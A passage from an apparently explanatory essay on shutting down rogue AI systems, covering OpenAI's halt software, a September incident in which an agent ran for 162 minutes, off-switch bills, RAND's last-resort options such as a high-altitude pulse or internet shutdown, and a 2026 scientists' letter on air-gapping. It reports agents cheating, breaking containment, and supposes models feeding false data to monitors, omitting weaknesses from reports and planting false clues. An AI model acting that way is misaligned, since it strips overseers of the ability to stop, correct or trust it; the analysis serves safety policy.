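An AI is much easier to stop before it spreads, while it is still on its developer's computers. But turning off the power, which Turing mentioned doing at strategic moments, has become harder since his time. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers have designed these to keep running when any one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. Customers want this reliability, but it also makes the models hard to switch off.

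OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes software that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. If the software goes down, the models stop too. An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing Control Room, although it might gain something by feeding it false information.

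The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run. In September the agent was online for about 162 minutes: 12 before the alarm, 3 more until a person acknowledged it, and the rest before anyone managed to stop the run. If that person had decided at once and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the total would have been less than 16 minutes. Most of the saving depends on a quick decision, and the person on duty may not want to wreck an expensive training run over a possible false alarm. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI also aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes to worrying behaviour by its strongest unreleased models. That would probably have been soon enough for the July agents, which needed up to four hours to develop their general method of cheating, but it may not be for agents that work faster.

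American politicians disagree about who should decide when to shut down a dangerous AI system. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down such a system. Senator John Kennedy's bill, which another senator blocked, would leave control of the off switch with the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state officials in September to work towards an off switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may be the most useful part, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop in September that failed when the company needed it.

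A company knows its own systems better than an official does, but it loses money whenever it shuts them down. OpenAI could bear its September pause partly because the pause affected models that customers didn't yet rely on. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and programmers use all day would be harder. *Takeover Not Required* describes a hypothetical hospital where more patients would die each week without the AI. Even an official with full legal authority might hesitate to shut it down there.

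### Last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, no developer's halt system would reach it. Michael Vermeer of RAND, who had also worked on the extinction study, considered how governments might respond in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025). He examined three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and by itself: setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

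The pulse would be meant to burn out the electronics the AI runs on. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, and in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, about 300 streetlights went out. A pulse can reach anything with a direct line of sight to the explosion. From that height, the distance to the horizon along the ground is

$$6371 \times \arccos\left(\frac{6371}{6371 + 400}\right) \approx 2200\ \text{km},$$

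far enough for one bomb over Kansas to reach most of the United States. Reaching a computer and destroying it are different things, though. Most of Hawaii's streetlights stayed on, and modern chips are more delicate but often sit inside metal cases. The metal cage that Bostrom considered as a box for an AI would also protect the AI from the pulse.

The electricity grid has no such shielding, so a pulse strong enough to be useful could wreck large transformers, which already take more than two years to replace. It would also damage satellites, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. An AI with copies on several continents would survive unless someone set off pulses over all of them.

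Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly. According to a summary of the options by the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, it could involve interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between networks, but a complete disconnection may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes. The variety that makes the internet hard to take over also makes it hard to turn off. In 2011 Egypt's government disconnected almost the whole country for five days by giving orders to a few providers, but nobody can give such an order worldwide.

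A successful shutdown would also be extremely expensive. The world economy produces about $117 trillion a year. If losing the internet cut that by only a tenth, one week would cost

$$\frac{117{,}000}{365} \times 0.1 \times 7 \approx 224\ \text{billion dollars}.$$

That is about as much as the damage Amodei feared from the botnet, so the shutdown would make sense only if a government faced something much worse. Engineers trying to remove the AI would also lose their means of working together, while any copy with a power supply could wait for the connection to return.

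The third option is to release another AI, which might hunt down the rogue one or crowd it out of the computers it uses. This does the least damage if it works. But a program that can spread across the internet and beat a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as its target, so the people releasing it would have to be sure of its aims. If they knew how to do that, the rogue AI probably wouldn't exist. Tools that only detect copies of the rogue AI seem safer, and they would shorten the time each copy survives.

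All three measures also depend on a government knowing what it is fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. A government that suspected a foreign army would respond very differently, so an AI could gain a lot of time by leaving false clues.

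### Keeping models off the internet

Because the last resorts are so bad, many scientists would rather keep dangerous models off the internet. On 13 October 2026, more than 400 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that had broken containment during testing. The signatories want developers to air-gap advanced models with strong hacking skills by default (dpa-AFX, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 2026; Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026).

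An air gap would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which strongly supports the letter's case. It would not fix the known weaknesses of containment, such as covert channels and the people who read the output. It also makes tests less realistic, because a model that has never used the real internet may behave differently once it has access, so some AI companies want their security tests to include online access. Federico Charosky, the founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that "we can't put this genie back in the box".

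OpenAI trains its frontier models offline and has its strongest models continually test the containment. This testing should find many weaknesses that people would miss. But if a model were trying to escape, it would have a reason to leave a weakness out of its report, so someone else needs to check too.

An air gap becomes difficult to keep after training, because people pay for agents largely for what they can do online. The models that are best at ordinary programming also tend to be good at hacking, so a rule requiring an air gap "by default" could cover most of the industry's best products, depending on how strictly regulators read it and what evidence of safety they would accept before a model was connected. A company that kept its best model offline while its rivals sold theirs would face the commercial pressure that Vinge described in 1993.

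The letter's other main proposal costs much less. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that the signers want an international body to set containment standards and record failures. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a similar body, which would also regulate the testing and release of models.

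Under such a rule, Australia shouldn't have had to wait from June to September to learn about its Medicare portal. Other developers could have checked their own sandboxes for the same faults during those months. The rule would depend on companies noticing and admitting their failures, so it would work best alongside outside investigators who could choose which weeks to examine.
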